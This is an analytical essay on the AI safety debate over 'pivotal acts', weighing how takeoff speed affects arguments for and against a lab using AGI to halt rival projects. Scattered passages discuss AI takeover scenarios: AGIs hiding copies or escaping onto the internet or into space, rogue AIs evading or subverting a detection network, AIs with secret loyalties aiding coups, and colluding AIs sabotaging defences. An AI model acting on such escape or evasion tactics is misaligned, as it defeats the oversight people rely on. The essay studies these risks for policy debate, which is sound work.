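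One reply was that nobody can easily outgrow the rest of the world for long. The fastest way to grow is to trade, and trade also benefits the other side. Tesla's revenue grew by about 50% a year for a decade because it began with a tiny share of the car market, and its growth has to slow as that share increases. This is a good reason to doubt that a law-abiding company could take over the world by selling things. The argument is less reassuring about an AI willing to steal, because theft doesn't enrich the victim.

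Part of the disagreement is over what "pivotal act" means. One alignment researcher hoped that people would develop a cheap way to align AI, that almost everyone would adopt it, and that regulators would catch the rest. He expected Yudkowsky to reply that this was a pivotal act and that it relied on an impossibly cheap alignment method. People who had learned about pivotal acts second-hand instead concluded that the plan would end in disaster, because it included nothing as dramatic as melting all GPUs.

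Under Arbital's broad definition, the researcher's plan would count as a pivotal act if it ended the danger for good. He and Yudkowsky would then disagree mainly about how hard alignment is.

### Whether AI becomes useful before it becomes dangerous

A gradual takeoff seems to offer another reason for hope. A commenter on *AGI Ruin* thought the essay assumed a gap between weak systems, which can neither kill anyone nor help with alignment, and strong ones, which can do both. If progress is continuous, there should be moderately strong systems in between that people could use to solve the remaining problems.

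Another commenter replied that continuity isn't enough, because useful capabilities also need to arrive before dangerous ones. Suppose an AI becomes dangerous at eight times the reference level and able to perform a pivotal act at 16 times. However slowly it improves, it will become dangerous first. A slow takeoff would then be worse in one respect, because the world would spend a year with a dangerous AI that can't yet perform a pivotal act, compared with a month in a fast takeoff. If the thresholds were reversed, a slow takeoff would give people a year to use the AI safely.

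The commenter suggested that the best way to show that useful capabilities come first would be to name a pivotal act that a safe AI could perform. People could then argue about whether that act was useful enough and whether the AI it required would be safe.

Christiano's approach makes this problem easier because helping with an alignment experiment or producing evidence of danger takes much less capability than designing nanomachines to destroy all GPUs. An AI too weak for a pivotal act could still do some of this work. If several small improvements can replace one large act, AI can therefore become useful at a lower and probably safer level of capability.

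Developers may also be able to directly change the order in which AI gains capabilities. *Differential acceleration of alignment-relevant capabilities*, a LessWrong post, describes the goal of getting AI to fully automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches even more dangerous capabilities. This could help at any takeoff speed, because it depends on which skills the AI acquires first. It could also backfire, since the skills that make an AI a good safety researcher may make it a good AI researcher in general and so speed up the dangerous capabilities too.

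A gradual takeoff gives developers more chances to find mistakes. They can test each system before building a slightly stronger one, and a small change is less likely to produce a new kind of failure. But small risks can add up. If each of 20 steps has an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is about 18%. Developers may also check each step less carefully because it looks much like the previous one.

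### When slower defences fail

*Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*, another LessWrong post, considers when the world would still need a pivotal act in a decentralised takeoff, where the best AI is only slightly better than the next. The answer depends on what a war between AIs would be like. The post concludes that a pivotal act is necessary if people can cheaply or quietly develop a weapon that either is easier to attack with than to defend against or lets a small advantage in intelligence outweigh a large disadvantage in resources.

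Nuclear weapons are very hard to defend against, but only about nine countries have them, partly because they require scarce uranium and a complicated production process. If anyone could cause a nuclear explosion with cheap household materials, international controls would have little chance of working. Yudkowsky's favourite example, nanotechnology that an AI could develop for a few hundred dollars, would be both cheap and very hard to defend against.

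If no such weapon exists, a pivotal act seems much less necessary. Many reasonably well-aligned AIs could defend the world against a slightly stronger hostile one, as long as they didn't conspire with it. But the post is pessimistic, because the attacker can choose any kind of attack and defenders have to be ready for all of them. Each new generation of AI may also discover new weapons, so a world that is safe now might not be safe a few months later.

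A reader of the post objected that weapons that decisively favor the attacker are rare in history. By the post's logic, the reader argued, Russia should have defeated Ukraine easily because it could choose among many ways to attack. The author wasn't sure how to answer, but suggested that most aggressors want to conquer a country, not annihilate it, and that people mainly remember wars that were evenly matched enough to last.

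Others have suggested that AGIs could deter one another as nuclear powers do. An AGI could keep so many hidden copies of itself that no first strike would destroy them all, and threaten to retaliate. Defenders of pivotal acts doubt this would work, because nuclear deterrence relies on governments caring about their citizens and cities. An AGI might care about nothing on Earth and be able to send backups of itself into space.

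These disputes are not about takeoff speed, since someone who believes in cheap, unstoppable weapons can expect a gradual takeoff and still think the world needs a pivotal act. But that doesn't commit them to a unilateral one. The post concludes that the world probably needs something like a pivotal act, but allows for a state or a coalition of states to carry it out. That is probably more realistic in a gradual takeoff, because no single project would have a large lead.

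Seth Herd, who works on alignment, thinks a pivotal act in a slow takeoff is likely to be bloody and dangerous, and could even involve nuclear strikes. He considers a world in which people have solved alignment well enough for AGIs to obey their operators, and several groups have AGIs that can improve themselves. Someone may still need to stop the spread of AGI, but no group is far ahead, so whoever tries will have to overcome rivals with similar AIs. People might keep putting off the act because of the danger, and the harm would grow while they waited.

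Herd also worries that the worst group could act first and control the future. Ethical people hesitate to risk mass destruction, so they are unlikely to begin by telling their AGI to hide and build a robot army, but someone who wants to rule the world may have no such hesitation.

Herd's argument is a reason to limit how many actors have AGI, but not a good reason for a well-meaning project to plan an attack. By the crude rule from the Hex games, a leader with 1.4 times its rival's capability would lose about four times in ten, and even a victory might kill millions of people. If Herd is right, waiting is dangerous too, because it lets someone who cares less about the harm strike first.

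## The legitimacy objections, and which of them depend on takeoff speed

A project with an overwhelming lead might carry out a pivotal act without starting a war, but it would still overrule people who never agreed to it. Critch made the best-known case against planning such an act in two 2022 posts. He accepts much of the argument for acting, but does not think the first lab to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down the others by force.

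He used "force" to mean any method that violates, or threatens to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. Sabotage, a mass propaganda campaign and an ultimatum backed by a show of power would all count, even if nobody got hurt.

### What the plan costs before anyone acts

Critch's main objection is to the effects of planning a pivotal act in the years before it happens. A lab that means to shut down its competitors has to hire people who will adopt, or at least tolerate, a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Staff who see other institutions as future targets cannot easily work with them in good faith, and those institutions will stop wanting to help the lab.

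He expected the same attitude to damage the lab from within. A few founders may trust one another, but as the team grows, people no longer know all their colleagues, and some leave for other institutions. A recruit who voices an ordinary doubt about the plan may look like an outsider. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch described how a chief executive might worry that an employee willing to violate other companies' boundaries for the greater good would do the same to the employer, and walk out with a copy of the AI.

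If the team got hold of a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the lab down. People who have prepared for years to make a difference may find it hard to admit that it is the wrong time to act.

Rivals would react as well. Critch thought they would hear of the plan, partly because staff move between companies. They would then take more risks to win, because the winner would take everything, including the chance to apply its own ideas about safety. They might also fear being hurt if an operation against their hardware went wrong. Some might try to perform a pivotal act first.

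These predictions are plausible but untested, because no leading lab has publicly adopted such a plan. The closest real case is the arms race that Yudkowsky blamed on Musk, who has said he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. That fits Critch's view that people race when they fear someone else will control AGI. But the case also suggests that a lead frightens rivals whether or not the leader plans sabotage, so such a plan may add little to the racing.

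One commenter doubted that a lab's intentions matter at all, arguing that a lab with an aligned AGI would ask it what to do. The AGI would talk the lab out of a mistaken unilateral act, or talk a reluctant lab into one that was the best option. Competitors can foresee this, so they should care about whether a unilateral act would succeed, not the lab's earlier attitude. Another reader pointed out that a pivotal process might prevent anyone from building autonomous AGI, and the commenter agreed that the argument did not cover that case. The argument also leaves most of the harms Critch described in place, because the lab would be hiring people and alarming its rivals for years before it had an AGI to ask.

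### Critch's alternative, and the time it needs

Critch also found a gap in the argument for pivotal acts. Defenders reason that if the first group with a safe AGI allows other projects to continue, one of them will eventually cause a catastrophe. Critch agrees, but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows", because others can also stop these projects. He argued that a lab will probably develop other surprising capabilities before AGI. It can show these to neutral, influential people who had not believed such things were possible or worrying, and they can help bring in regulation. The lab then does not need to do everything by force at the last minute.

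This reply assumes gradual progress. The lab needs capabilities that are alarming but not yet catastrophic, and outsiders need time to examine them, agree on what they mean and pass rules. In the previous section's model, faster doubling cut that time from years to months. If an AI went from unimpressive to overpowering within weeks, the lab would have nothing to show anyone until it was too late for outsiders to respond.

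Some of the warning can come before takeoff begins, as the public reaction to ChatGPT and GPT-4 did. So Critch's reply fails only if the final stage is fast and earlier systems have not persuaded anyone powerful. Persuasion can also backfire, because an official who sees an alarming demonstration may decide that the country has to get the technology first instead of restricting it.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware quickly in an emergency, for example if an AGI has escaped onto the internet or a reckless state is building one unsafely. Methods aimed only at hardware would do much less harm than explosives. But he rejects the idea that AGI developers should be the ones planning to build these capabilities.

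This distinction holds up better in a fast takeoff than his first reply does. Public authorities can prepare an emergency capability years in advance, and the faster they expect the takeoff to be, the earlier they have to start. They need agreement beforehand, whereas a lab that hopes to persuade outsiders with demonstrations needs time during the takeoff.

In his second post, Critch called the more general version of this idea a "pivotal process", which reaches the same outcome as a pivotal act through many acts by many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can physically shut down equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each carried out a part, such as designing the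 devices or installing them on their own territory.

Critch thinks the process would be safer because it would change the world piece by piece, and more practical because the participants would not keep alarming everyone else or need staff who think like villains. He does not claim that humanity will manage to coordinate. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no AI weak enough to be safe could perform a pivotal act. Yudkowsky concludes from this that someone will have to use a dangerously strong AI, but Critch concludes that no single actor should try.

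Yudkowsky replied that the immune system sounded harmless only because Critch had left it vague. He asked about the world dictatorship that would operate the devices, including how it would monitor every computer and what violence it would use against countries that refused to take part. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs in order to be frank that these things are scary. His point is fair, because although spreading the work among many institutions avoids the objection that one lab is deciding for everyone, the countries that refuse would still be overruled.

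Other readers asked whether such a system could detect a rogue AI at all. One of them described four ways to build the detector, each with a serious flaw:

- If it is imprecise and quick to act, it shuts down innocent computers everywhere.
- If it is imprecise and slow to act, a rogue AI can escape its notice.
- If it is precise and never updated, its designers must have solved a very hard problem with no later corrections.
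- If constant updates keep it precise, a rogue AI can attack the people and software that supply the updates.

A commenter with a career in hardware and software systems thought engineers could limit the damage, partly by having a person review every alarm before the system acted. The commenter also asked what a system based in the United States would do if it located a rogue AI in China or Russia.

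Whether people can review an alarm before an emergency system acts depends on takeoff speed. In a gradual takeoff, officials could spend a day checking the alarm and talking to their counterparts abroad. In a fast one, a day might be too long, and the designers would have to let the system act, even across borders, without asking anyone. A shared system would then be a constant threat to every country it covered.

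Nobody in the discussion named a pivotal process that would clearly work. One reader said that a typical pivotal act obviously leaves no other actor with the hardware to build an AGI. The reader could not see how a process would achieve that, and thought any advantages of spreading the work were moot without a good concrete example. Critch had asked readers to set aside whether the immune system would be enough, because he wanted to discuss how people could bring about such an outcome, whatever it was.

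### Power that does not stay narrow

Critch worries mostly about the effects of planning an act, while Christiano, in his 2022 reply to *AGI Ruin*, worried about the power that success would require. A lab that can enforce even a narrow policy on the whole world, such as a ban on building AGI, must have enough hard power to overrule the United States and China. That power would also let it dictate a new world order, so states would treat the lab as a threat to their existence.

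Defenders describe a pivotal act as deliberately limited, but the limit depends only on the operators' intentions, which outsiders cannot check. The operators may also be unable to stop after one act. Yudkowsky thought they would need a veto over later uses of AGI, and if they kept it, they would in effect be governing the world's most important technology.

Takeoff speed affects how a government would respond to such a group. Suppose officials think that losing to the project would be 100 times as bad as wrongly seizing a company. They then have reason to seize the company as soon as they put its chance of success above 1%. In a gradual takeoff, they can often wait and find out more. In a fast one, they may be too late to do anything once the takeoff is under way, so they have reason to act on suspicion alone. A project that understood this would want to hide its progress, which would make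 officials more suspicious of every leading lab.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the Ethereum blockchain, wrote that the default plan of many people who worry about AI amounts to a minimal AI world government. He gave two examples, a proposed multinational consortium to build AGI and the pivotal act. He objected that too many plans would give a few people "extreme and opaque power" and hope they use it wisely. To show how this can go wrong, he cited OpenAI's board, which had just tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, for reasons it would not explain until employees threatened to quit en masse.

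Buterin's main practical objection was that people do not trust any particular institution with this power. He ran nine Twitter polls asking whether people would rather have one entity (a company, government or multinational body, depending on the poll) monopolise AI with a decade's head start or have AI delayed by a decade for everyone. A majority chose delay in all nine polls, by at least two to one in seven of them.

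These polls are weak evidence of what the public wants. Buterin acknowledged that each one was small, and people who follow the founder of a decentralised currency probably distrust central authority more than most. The polls also offered a ten-year delay as the alternative to a monopoly, but somebody would have to enforce that delay on everyone, and the case for a pivotal act is that nobody could do this without powerful AI. The results do show that respondents objected to monopoly itself, since they rejected one run by a government or multinational body as well as one run by a private company.

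Buterin did not think the alternative some people hope for, in which many companies develop AIs and none becomes far more powerful than the rest, was stable either. He compared it with Ethereum, where the share of the network running the most popular software fell from above 70% to under 45%, but only because people worked to reduce it. He thought a balance would be harder to keep with superintelligent AI, because the strongest AI might improve itself and pull ahead so quickly that nothing could restore the balance. He still opposed handing control to a small group, even though he saw the risk of a fast takeoff. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure computers and protection against pandemics, and building tools that enhance human thinking.

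In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he connected power to takeoff speed more directly. If everyone's capabilities grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratios between their capabilities stay the same. If growth speeds up, the leader's advantage widens, and a sudden leap could let whoever makes it first take over. On this reasoning, a fast takeoff makes it easier for one project to perform a pivotal act and also makes that project more dangerous.

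Buterin kept to this position when he thought superintelligence might be close. According to Bitcoinist, a cryptocurrency news site, he wrote in January 2025 that it could arrive in as little as five years, and still argued for decentralised defence, now alongside liability rules and regulation. That July, *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) again relied on defensive technology, this time in answer to a widely read scenario in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or annihilation by 2030. One critic objected that the best AIs in the scenario have formed an alliance and would be the ones developing the defences, so they could build them badly or not at all. The critic thought Buterin's approach needed many more independent AIs than the scenario allows.

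### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Research since then has described the danger of concentrated power in more detail. Tom Davidson, whose forecast of a fast but continuous takeoff appeared earlier, wrote *AI-enabled coups* with two colleagues at the research organisation Forethought (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025). The report considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at the skills needed to seize power, including weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyber offence. According to Forethought's summary, the people most likely to stage a coup are the leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

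Today even a dictator needs soldiers and officials who are willing to obey, and they sometimes refuse. Buterin made a similar point about armies of robots, which would remove this check. The report identifies three risk factors:

- AI systems could replace human staff and be loyal only to the leaders of an institution.
- AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the capabilities that make a coup possible.

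The report is not about pivotal acts, but a unilateral one would depend on at least two of these conditions. The lab's AI would have to obey only its operators, and only they could have access to it, because otherwise rivals could resist. The project that Yudkowsky considered adequate in 2017 would have met both conditions by design. The report's remedies would make such a project impossible. Davidson and colleagues want labs to enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best AI with multiple stakeholders. They also want governments to oversee frontier projects more closely and buy critical systems from several independent providers.

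Davidson and colleagues distinguish concentration between AI projects from concentration within a leading one. A fast takeoff could increase both. If a lab's executives can use a new model three months before the public can, their private model is only 1.2 times as capable as the public one when capability doubles every 12 months, but eight times as capable when it doubles every month. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025) also covers the speed of capability gains and the automation of AI research as risk factors. Automation matters because a lab that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who might notice a plot and refuse to help.

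Solving alignment would not remove this danger, and could make it worse. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that AGI poses a catastrophic risk whether or not it is aligned. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while an aligned one would do what its operators want, so anyone with a monopoly on it could take control of everyone else. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung doubt that any human can be trusted with so much power. Giving AGI to more people does not solve the problem, because any one of them could try to subjugate the rest.

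A pivotal act assumes that someone has avoided misalignment, but that leaves the risk of misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think avoiding one risk does not have to mean accepting the other, since some approaches to alignment would not, in principle, make misuse easier. They argue, however, that many current techniques plausibly do. Their argument does not depend on takeoff speed, since AGI that took decades to arrive could still give its owners the power to misuse it. Speed mainly affects how likely AGI is to have only one owner.

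### Which objections survive a fast takeoff

The table sorts the objections by whether they would carry more or less weight if takeoff were fast.

| Objection | Weight in a fast takeoff | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could stop the danger once a lab shows them what is coming | Weaker | Governments have less time to understand the warning and respond |
| The lab loses the trust of other institutions | Somewhat weaker | It loses as much trust, but there is less time to make use of cooperation |
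| Nobody authorised the act or consented to it | Unchanged | Fast progress does not give anyone authority |
| The plan breeds distrust inside the team | Unchanged | Most of the damage happens before takeoff |
| The plan harms the reputation of AI safety | Unchanged | The harm starts when people hear of the plan |
| The team may use its AI rashly | Stronger | It has less time to test the AI or reconsider |
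| Rivals race harder out of fear | Stronger | Coming second is worse |
| States treat the project as a threat | Stronger before takeoff, weaker during it | States have reason to strike early and may have no chance later |
| A few people gain power over everyone | Stronger, if the leader keeps its lead | The same lead in months gives a larger advantage |

Several of these costs depend more on when AGI arrives than on how fast takeoff is. Distrust builds up while a lab is known to have the plan, so it would have more time to build up if AGI were 20 years away than if it were two.

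The last row is conditional because a faster takeoff may also shorten the leader's lead, as Kokotajlo's correction to his own argument implies. In that case the danger of concentrated power does not grow, but no project can perform a unilateral pivotal act either, because a lead large enough for the act is also large enough for a takeover.

People who expect rapid progress have themselves treated speed as a cause of concentrated power. *AI 2027*, the scenario by Kokotajlo and several colleagues that Buterin answered, ends in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, according to Rodriguez and Cox. In July 2026, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), members of the same team argued that slowing AI development would reduce several problems at once, including governments' lack of time and the concentration of power in a few companies and countries.

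A fast takeoff strengthens both the case for a pivotal act and one of the main objections to it, the concentration of power. Whether expecting a fast takeoff changes someone's mind about pivotal acts depends on how bad they think that concentration would be. In an example with invented numbers, a pivotal act in a gradual takeoff cuts the risk of extinction from 20% to 15% but creates a 20% chance of permanent dictatorship. In a fast takeoff, it cuts the risk from 70% to 40% and creates a 40% chance of dictatorship.

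Someone who considers permanent dictatorship half as bad as extinction would count a gain of 5 points and a loss of 10 in the gradual case, and would oppose the act. In the fast case, they would count a gain of 30 points and a loss of 20, and would support it. Someone who considers dictatorship 90% as bad as extinction would count a loss of 18 points in the gradual case and 36 in the fast case, and would oppose the act in both. Both people would give the concentration of power as their reason for opposing a pivotal act in a gradual takeoff, but only the first would support one if takeoff turned out to be fast.

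### Necessity and emergency

Defenders of pivotal acts mostly reply that one may be necessary. They think authority matters much less if the choice is between overruling everyone and letting everyone die. Many legal systems accept a similar argument on a smaller scale. Common law, for example, has long excused someone who destroys a house to stop a fire from burning down the town, even if the owner objects.

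A fast takeoff makes the comparison more convincing, because the danger is more immediate and there are fewer alternatives. But a pivotal act still differs from pulling down the house. Everyone in the town can see the fire, whereas experts disagree about whether an unaligned AGI would kill everyone. Pulling down the house also doesn't give anyone the power to rule the town. And the lab would have helped create the danger by building AGI, which would weaken its claim to an emergency exception.

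Another objection is that the act itself is risky. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky was willing to accept a gamble with more than a billion lives at stake, which is reasonable if everyone would otherwise die. But the act would impose that risk on billions of people who don't share his view of the danger and weren't asked.

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, argued in his replies to Critch that a pivotal act or process was necessary. He expected AGI to destroy the world within a few years of someone working out how to build it unless one came first. A lab that refuses to attempt a pivotal act may be safer in the sense that it is less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, he argued, but it may also be more likely to suffer one that someone else causes. He compared this to the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the US Food and Drug Administration blocked many tests, which reduced the risk that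 a faulty test would hurt someone but led to much more harm from the disease. He also expected careful projects to already be slower than careless ones, so the delay from requiring them to bring in more institutions could be fatal.

This reply depends on beliefs about takeoff, as a discussion between Bensinger and another commenter showed. The commenter thought they disagreed mainly about whether change tends to be continuous and how likely disaster is by default. Bensinger denied that he started from a general belief in sudden change. He thought AGI would be a new invention that either works or doesn't, and that general intelligence is very powerful. He argued that if both are true, people will have to act quickly or die, so a pivotal act is needed. Someone who thinks current AI will gradually develop into AGI has much less reason to accept that a pivotal act is needed.

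Even if an emergency would justify a pivotal act, it might not justify planning one in advance. Critch objects mostly to the planning, which he thinks would lead rivals to race and so make the emergency more likely. Bensinger answered that people who haven't prepared will have to improvise, and that rushing into a pivotal act at the last minute makes disaster more likely. Critch's proposal that someone other than the AGI developers should prepare emergency measures meets part of this concern, but it doesn't help if the only measure that would work requires an AGI, because then only the developers could take it.

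### The cost of making the idea undiscussable

Bensinger welcomed the idea of pivotal processes but objected to making people ashamed to talk about pivotal acts. Critch had said he wanted fewer ambiguous jokes about labs destroying their rivals' hardware, because these could frighten people who took them literally. Bensinger thought a stigma would also silence serious discussion.

He argued that someone who sees only a 10% chance that humanity will need a pivotal act should promote pivotal processes but also try to reduce the stigma around pivotal acts, so that people are prepared in either case. He wanted people to discuss the two options together and choose the best available plan, even if it sounded bad in a short summary. He feared that considering only processes would favour elaborate plans, whose many steps and participants would make it harder to see where they might fail.

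The other commenter gave pivotal acts only about a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being how the future is saved, if it is saved, and proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's option seriously. The commenter thought the stigma was instead against gentler proposals, at least on LessWrong, where many people already believed in sudden change and dismissed such proposals as too optimistic.

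One reader warned that if many people in AI safety advocate a pivotal act, the people who make decisions about AI will be less willing to trust or cooperate with them. Critch's and Bensinger's concerns therefore conflict, since the open discussion that would help people prepare could also make outsiders see them as a threat. A fast takeoff would make early discussion more important, because there would be no time for it later.

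The stigma also makes it harder to measure how far support for pivotal acts has declined. Bensinger guessed that most people who thought one was necessary were unwilling to discuss it publicly. If he was right, legitimacy objections may have reduced public support much more than private support, and some public support could return quickly if people became less afraid to voice it. His guess is hard to check, and he had a motive to believe that more people agreed with him than said so.

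### Whether government backing is enough

Some defenders answer that governments could back a pivotal act, since the definition doesn't require it to be unilateral. One commenter counted a sufficiently long moratorium as a pivotal act, but doubted that existing enforcement methods could sustain one until people had solved alignment. On this view, governments could back the whole plan and use limited AIs to make the moratorium more durable by improving cybersecurity and tracking computing hardware.

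One opponent found it hard to imagine even a single US government agency agreeing to launch a moratorium with superhuman means of enforcement, let alone the United States and the European Union agreeing on one. The opponent argued that such an act would surprise almost everyone with influence over the world, and that the resulting conflict and loss of trust could increase the risk of extinction even if AGI arrived later. The opponent therefore counted every such act as unilateral, whoever ordered it.

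Government backing answers only some of the legitimacy objections. An elected government has more authority than a private lab over its own citizens, but not over people in other countries, whose governments would still see the act as a threat. Government backing doesn't solve the problem of concentrated power either, since heads of state and military officials are on Forethought's list of people who might stage a coup. Respondents to Buterin's polls preferred delay to a monopoly, even one held by a government or a multinational body.

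Backing from many governments would answer more of the objections, but it takes longer to arrange, and a fast takeoff may not leave enough time. Governments could settle some of it beforehand by agreeing on who may order an emergency shutdown, what evidence would justify one, and who could reverse it. This would make Critch's emergency capability legitimate without long negotiations during the takeoff, but governments would have to take the danger seriously enough to negotiate while AI was still fairly weak.

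## The reasons people gave

Analysing the arguments can show which objections lose force in a fast takeoff, but not which ones changed anyone's mind. The best evidence for that is what people said about their own reasons and one another's. These statements need careful reading because most people made them while arguing with someone, and several were explaining views they did not hold.

### An explanation from the EA Forum

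The most direct explanation for the lack of interest in pivotal acts comes from the Effective Altruism Forum, in the comments on Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Many people in AI safety belong to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good.

Bensinger complained that effective altruists and LessWrong readers had avoided thinking about pivotal acts for years. He thought most of them already accepted that disaster would follow if several groups deployed AGI, but had not drawn the obvious conclusion that one of the first groups would have to stop AGI from spreading.

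Bensinger thought people avoided the idea of pivotal acts largely for social reasons. In his view, some people treated alignment as a puzzle and did not consider what to do with an aligned AI. Others took the danger seriously but started to worry about which ideas were acceptable to express, and pivotal acts sound strange and frightening.

Another commenter disagreed, arguing that many alignment researchers do not expect a world-destroying AGI to emerge suddenly from harmless systems, or any project to get a vast lead. These researchers expect plenty of early evidence of misalignment, and perhaps some smaller disasters, before any AI can destroy the world. So they do not think one leading project will have a short window for one decisive act. They want to keep the careful projects ahead and catch other projects' failures early, until everyone has adopted good alignment practices. The commenter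 concluded that researchers had ignored pivotal acts because they thought a sudden one "unnecessary in a slow takeoff world".

This is good evidence that beliefs about takeoff kept some people from taking up the idea. It is much weaker evidence of why anyone gave it up, because the commenter was explaining why researchers had never paid it much attention. The commenter was also defending those researchers against a charge of evasion, and so had a reason to describe their thinking generously. But the commenter agreed with Bensinger that many people had not thought about how to ensure overall success under any view of takeoff, partly because technical researchers are not used to asking such questions.

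Someone then asked how many researchers considered a fast takeoff unlikely enough to ignore. Christiano, for example, had put its probability at about 30%. The first commenter answered that Christiano's definition of a fast takeoff covers many futures without a jump that would allow a pivotal act, but accepted that researchers in a survey had given at least a 10% chance to scenarios where a pivotal act would be possible. If the field had divided its effort according to those odds, about one researcher in ten would have worked on the question. A belief in gradual takeoff can explain why pivotal acts were a low priority, but it does not fully explain why so few people discussed them.

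The commenter also quoted Scott Alexander, a blogger who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. Alexander had argued that a project able to destroy all its competitors should conclude that takeoff is fast, that the others are close behind, and that regulation was too weak to stop it from getting that far. The commenter agreed that a project so far ahead should perform a pivotal act. So at least one person who thought pivotal acts were irrelevant to the likely future would have supported one in the unlikely case that a project gained such a lead.

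Beliefs about takeoff speed can reduce support for pivotal acts without anyone considering and rejecting one. *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, a LessWrong post, describes how these beliefs change what people think their job is. In a fast takeoff, the danger never looks much more obvious than it does now, so people who are already worried will have to do most of the alignment research. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems appear earlier in weaker systems, where other people have reasons to fix them. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of the 2021 debates, draws a similar contrast, with technical research mattering most in a fast takeoff and governance in a slow one. Someone who expects a slow takeoff and goes to work on regulation may never ask what a single project with a huge lead should do.

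### Whether takeoff speed settles the disagreement

One reader of the EA Forum exchange suggested splitting the analysis by takeoff speed, because people who agree on the speed seem to have little left to disagree about. If that is right, legitimacy objections had almost no independent effect on support for pivotal acts.

In an exchange with Bensinger about the same plan, however, Christiano thought the real disagreement was about whether alignment can be competitive, that is, whether aligned AIs can be about as good as unaligned ones at jobs such as running factories, writing software and managing armies. If they can, the people using aligned AIs could hold their own against a smaller group using unaligned ones, and nobody would need a pivotal act. He thought Yudkowsky looked for a narrow task for AI to perform because Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make alignment competitive.

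Bensinger answered that competitiveness was not the main issue. He thought that even if aligned systems were exactly as powerful as the strongest unaligned ones five years after AGI was invented, somebody would still have to carry out a pivotal act immediately, because attackers have the advantage.

A third participant thought both of them had missed the point that Yudkowsky expects a hard takeoff. On that view, an unaligned AI might gain enormous power very quickly, so someone has to prevent that in advance. A safe AI matters only if it can do something concrete to help. Aligned systems that were competitive in many fields would not be enough unless they stayed aligned through the takeoff.

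Three people who knew the debate well traced the same disagreement to three different causes: how much extra effort alignment takes, how much advantage attackers have, and how fast takeoff will be. Bensinger's example also counts against the claim that takeoff speed determines whether people support a pivotal act, because he would still want one in a world that had already survived five years of AGI.

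Christiano's position would hold even if AI progress were very fast by the calendar, as long as the AIs were aligned. He agreed that humanity may eventually need strong international agreements, or even a world government, to control destructive technology. But he preferred to measure the time until then by how much thinking gets done. He estimated that the five calendar years after AI transforms the economy could contain many thousands of years' worth of thinking, done on humanity's behalf if AIs represent human interests well enough. He saw no reason for people today to solve such a distant problem by planning a lab's takeover of the world. He also objected that MIRI's staff seemed to think a strong world government was more likely to come from an AI lab than from gradual political change or conflict between states, and that they had never argued for this.

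Other people objected to the social consequences of pivotal acts, regardless of takeoff speed. In *Unilateral pivotal acts, and government-backed governance efforts to slow down AI capabilities*, an opponent who called every pivotal act unilateral expected such an act to do more harm than good, even if it bought time before a fast takeoff.

The term "slow takeoff" can cover several separate beliefs. Thomas Larsen, another co-author of *AI 2027*, lists takeoff speed in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* among the widely used concepts he would like people in AI safety to rely on less. He thinks people easily attach other beliefs to "slow takeoff", such as that the public will have recognized the danger or that alignment will be much easier. The EA Forum commenter's description of a slow takeoff included no sudden jump, no vast lead and plenty of early warning. A researcher could stop expecting any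 one of these and still expect the others.

### Nine people and their reasons

The table sorts the reasons of nine people who rejected the plan, doubted the argument for it or lost hope in it. "Not needed" means the person thought slower or more widely shared measures could remove the danger. "Not feasible" means the person doubted anyone could carry out an act successfully, for example because no project would have a large enough lead. "Too costly" refers to harm to reputation or to relations with labs and governments. The first two reasons mostly depend on takeoff, while "not legitimate" and "too costly" are legitimacy objections in the broad sense.

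| Person | Reasons given | Held the plan earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | Not needed; not feasible; too costly | No |
| Andrew Critch | Too costly; not legitimate; not needed; alignment too hard | No |
| Richard Ngo | Not needed (as the EA Forum commenter described his view) | No |
| Rohin Shah | None of the five | No |
| Jan Kulveit | Not needed; not feasible | No |
| Vitalik Buterin | Not legitimate | No |
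| Seth Herd | Not feasible without a war, if takeoff is slow | No |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Alignment too hard | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Alignment too hard | Yes |

"No" in the last column means only that they are not on record as supporting the plan.

Of the nine people, only Yudkowsky and Soares clearly gave up the plan, and neither gave takeoff speed or legitimacy as the reason. Those who did give these reasons were mostly explaining why they had never adopted the plan. Five gave a reason connected to takeoff and three gave a legitimacy objection, but Christiano and Critch gave both. The nine are not a representative sample, because they are people who wrote a lot in public and whose arguments others remembered.

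Classifying these reasons requires some judgement. I put Critch's agreement with Yudkowsky about weak AIs under "alignment too hard", although he uses it mainly to argue that no single actor should attempt a pivotal act. Herd still thinks somebody may have to act, but he objects to the harm it would cause.

Shah, an alignment researcher who debated Yudkowsky, fits none of the categories because he questioned a different premise. He saw no proof that an AI powerful enough to be useful must also aim to take over. He described a future in which developers keep making AIs more capable and train them through debate, where AIs argue against each other and a judge picks the winner. By luck, these AIs become able to set up a stable system for regulating AI, or to solve alignment, before they become the kind of AI that would take over the world to win a debate. He did not find this scenario reassuring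 and thought the chance of disaster in it might be about 30%.

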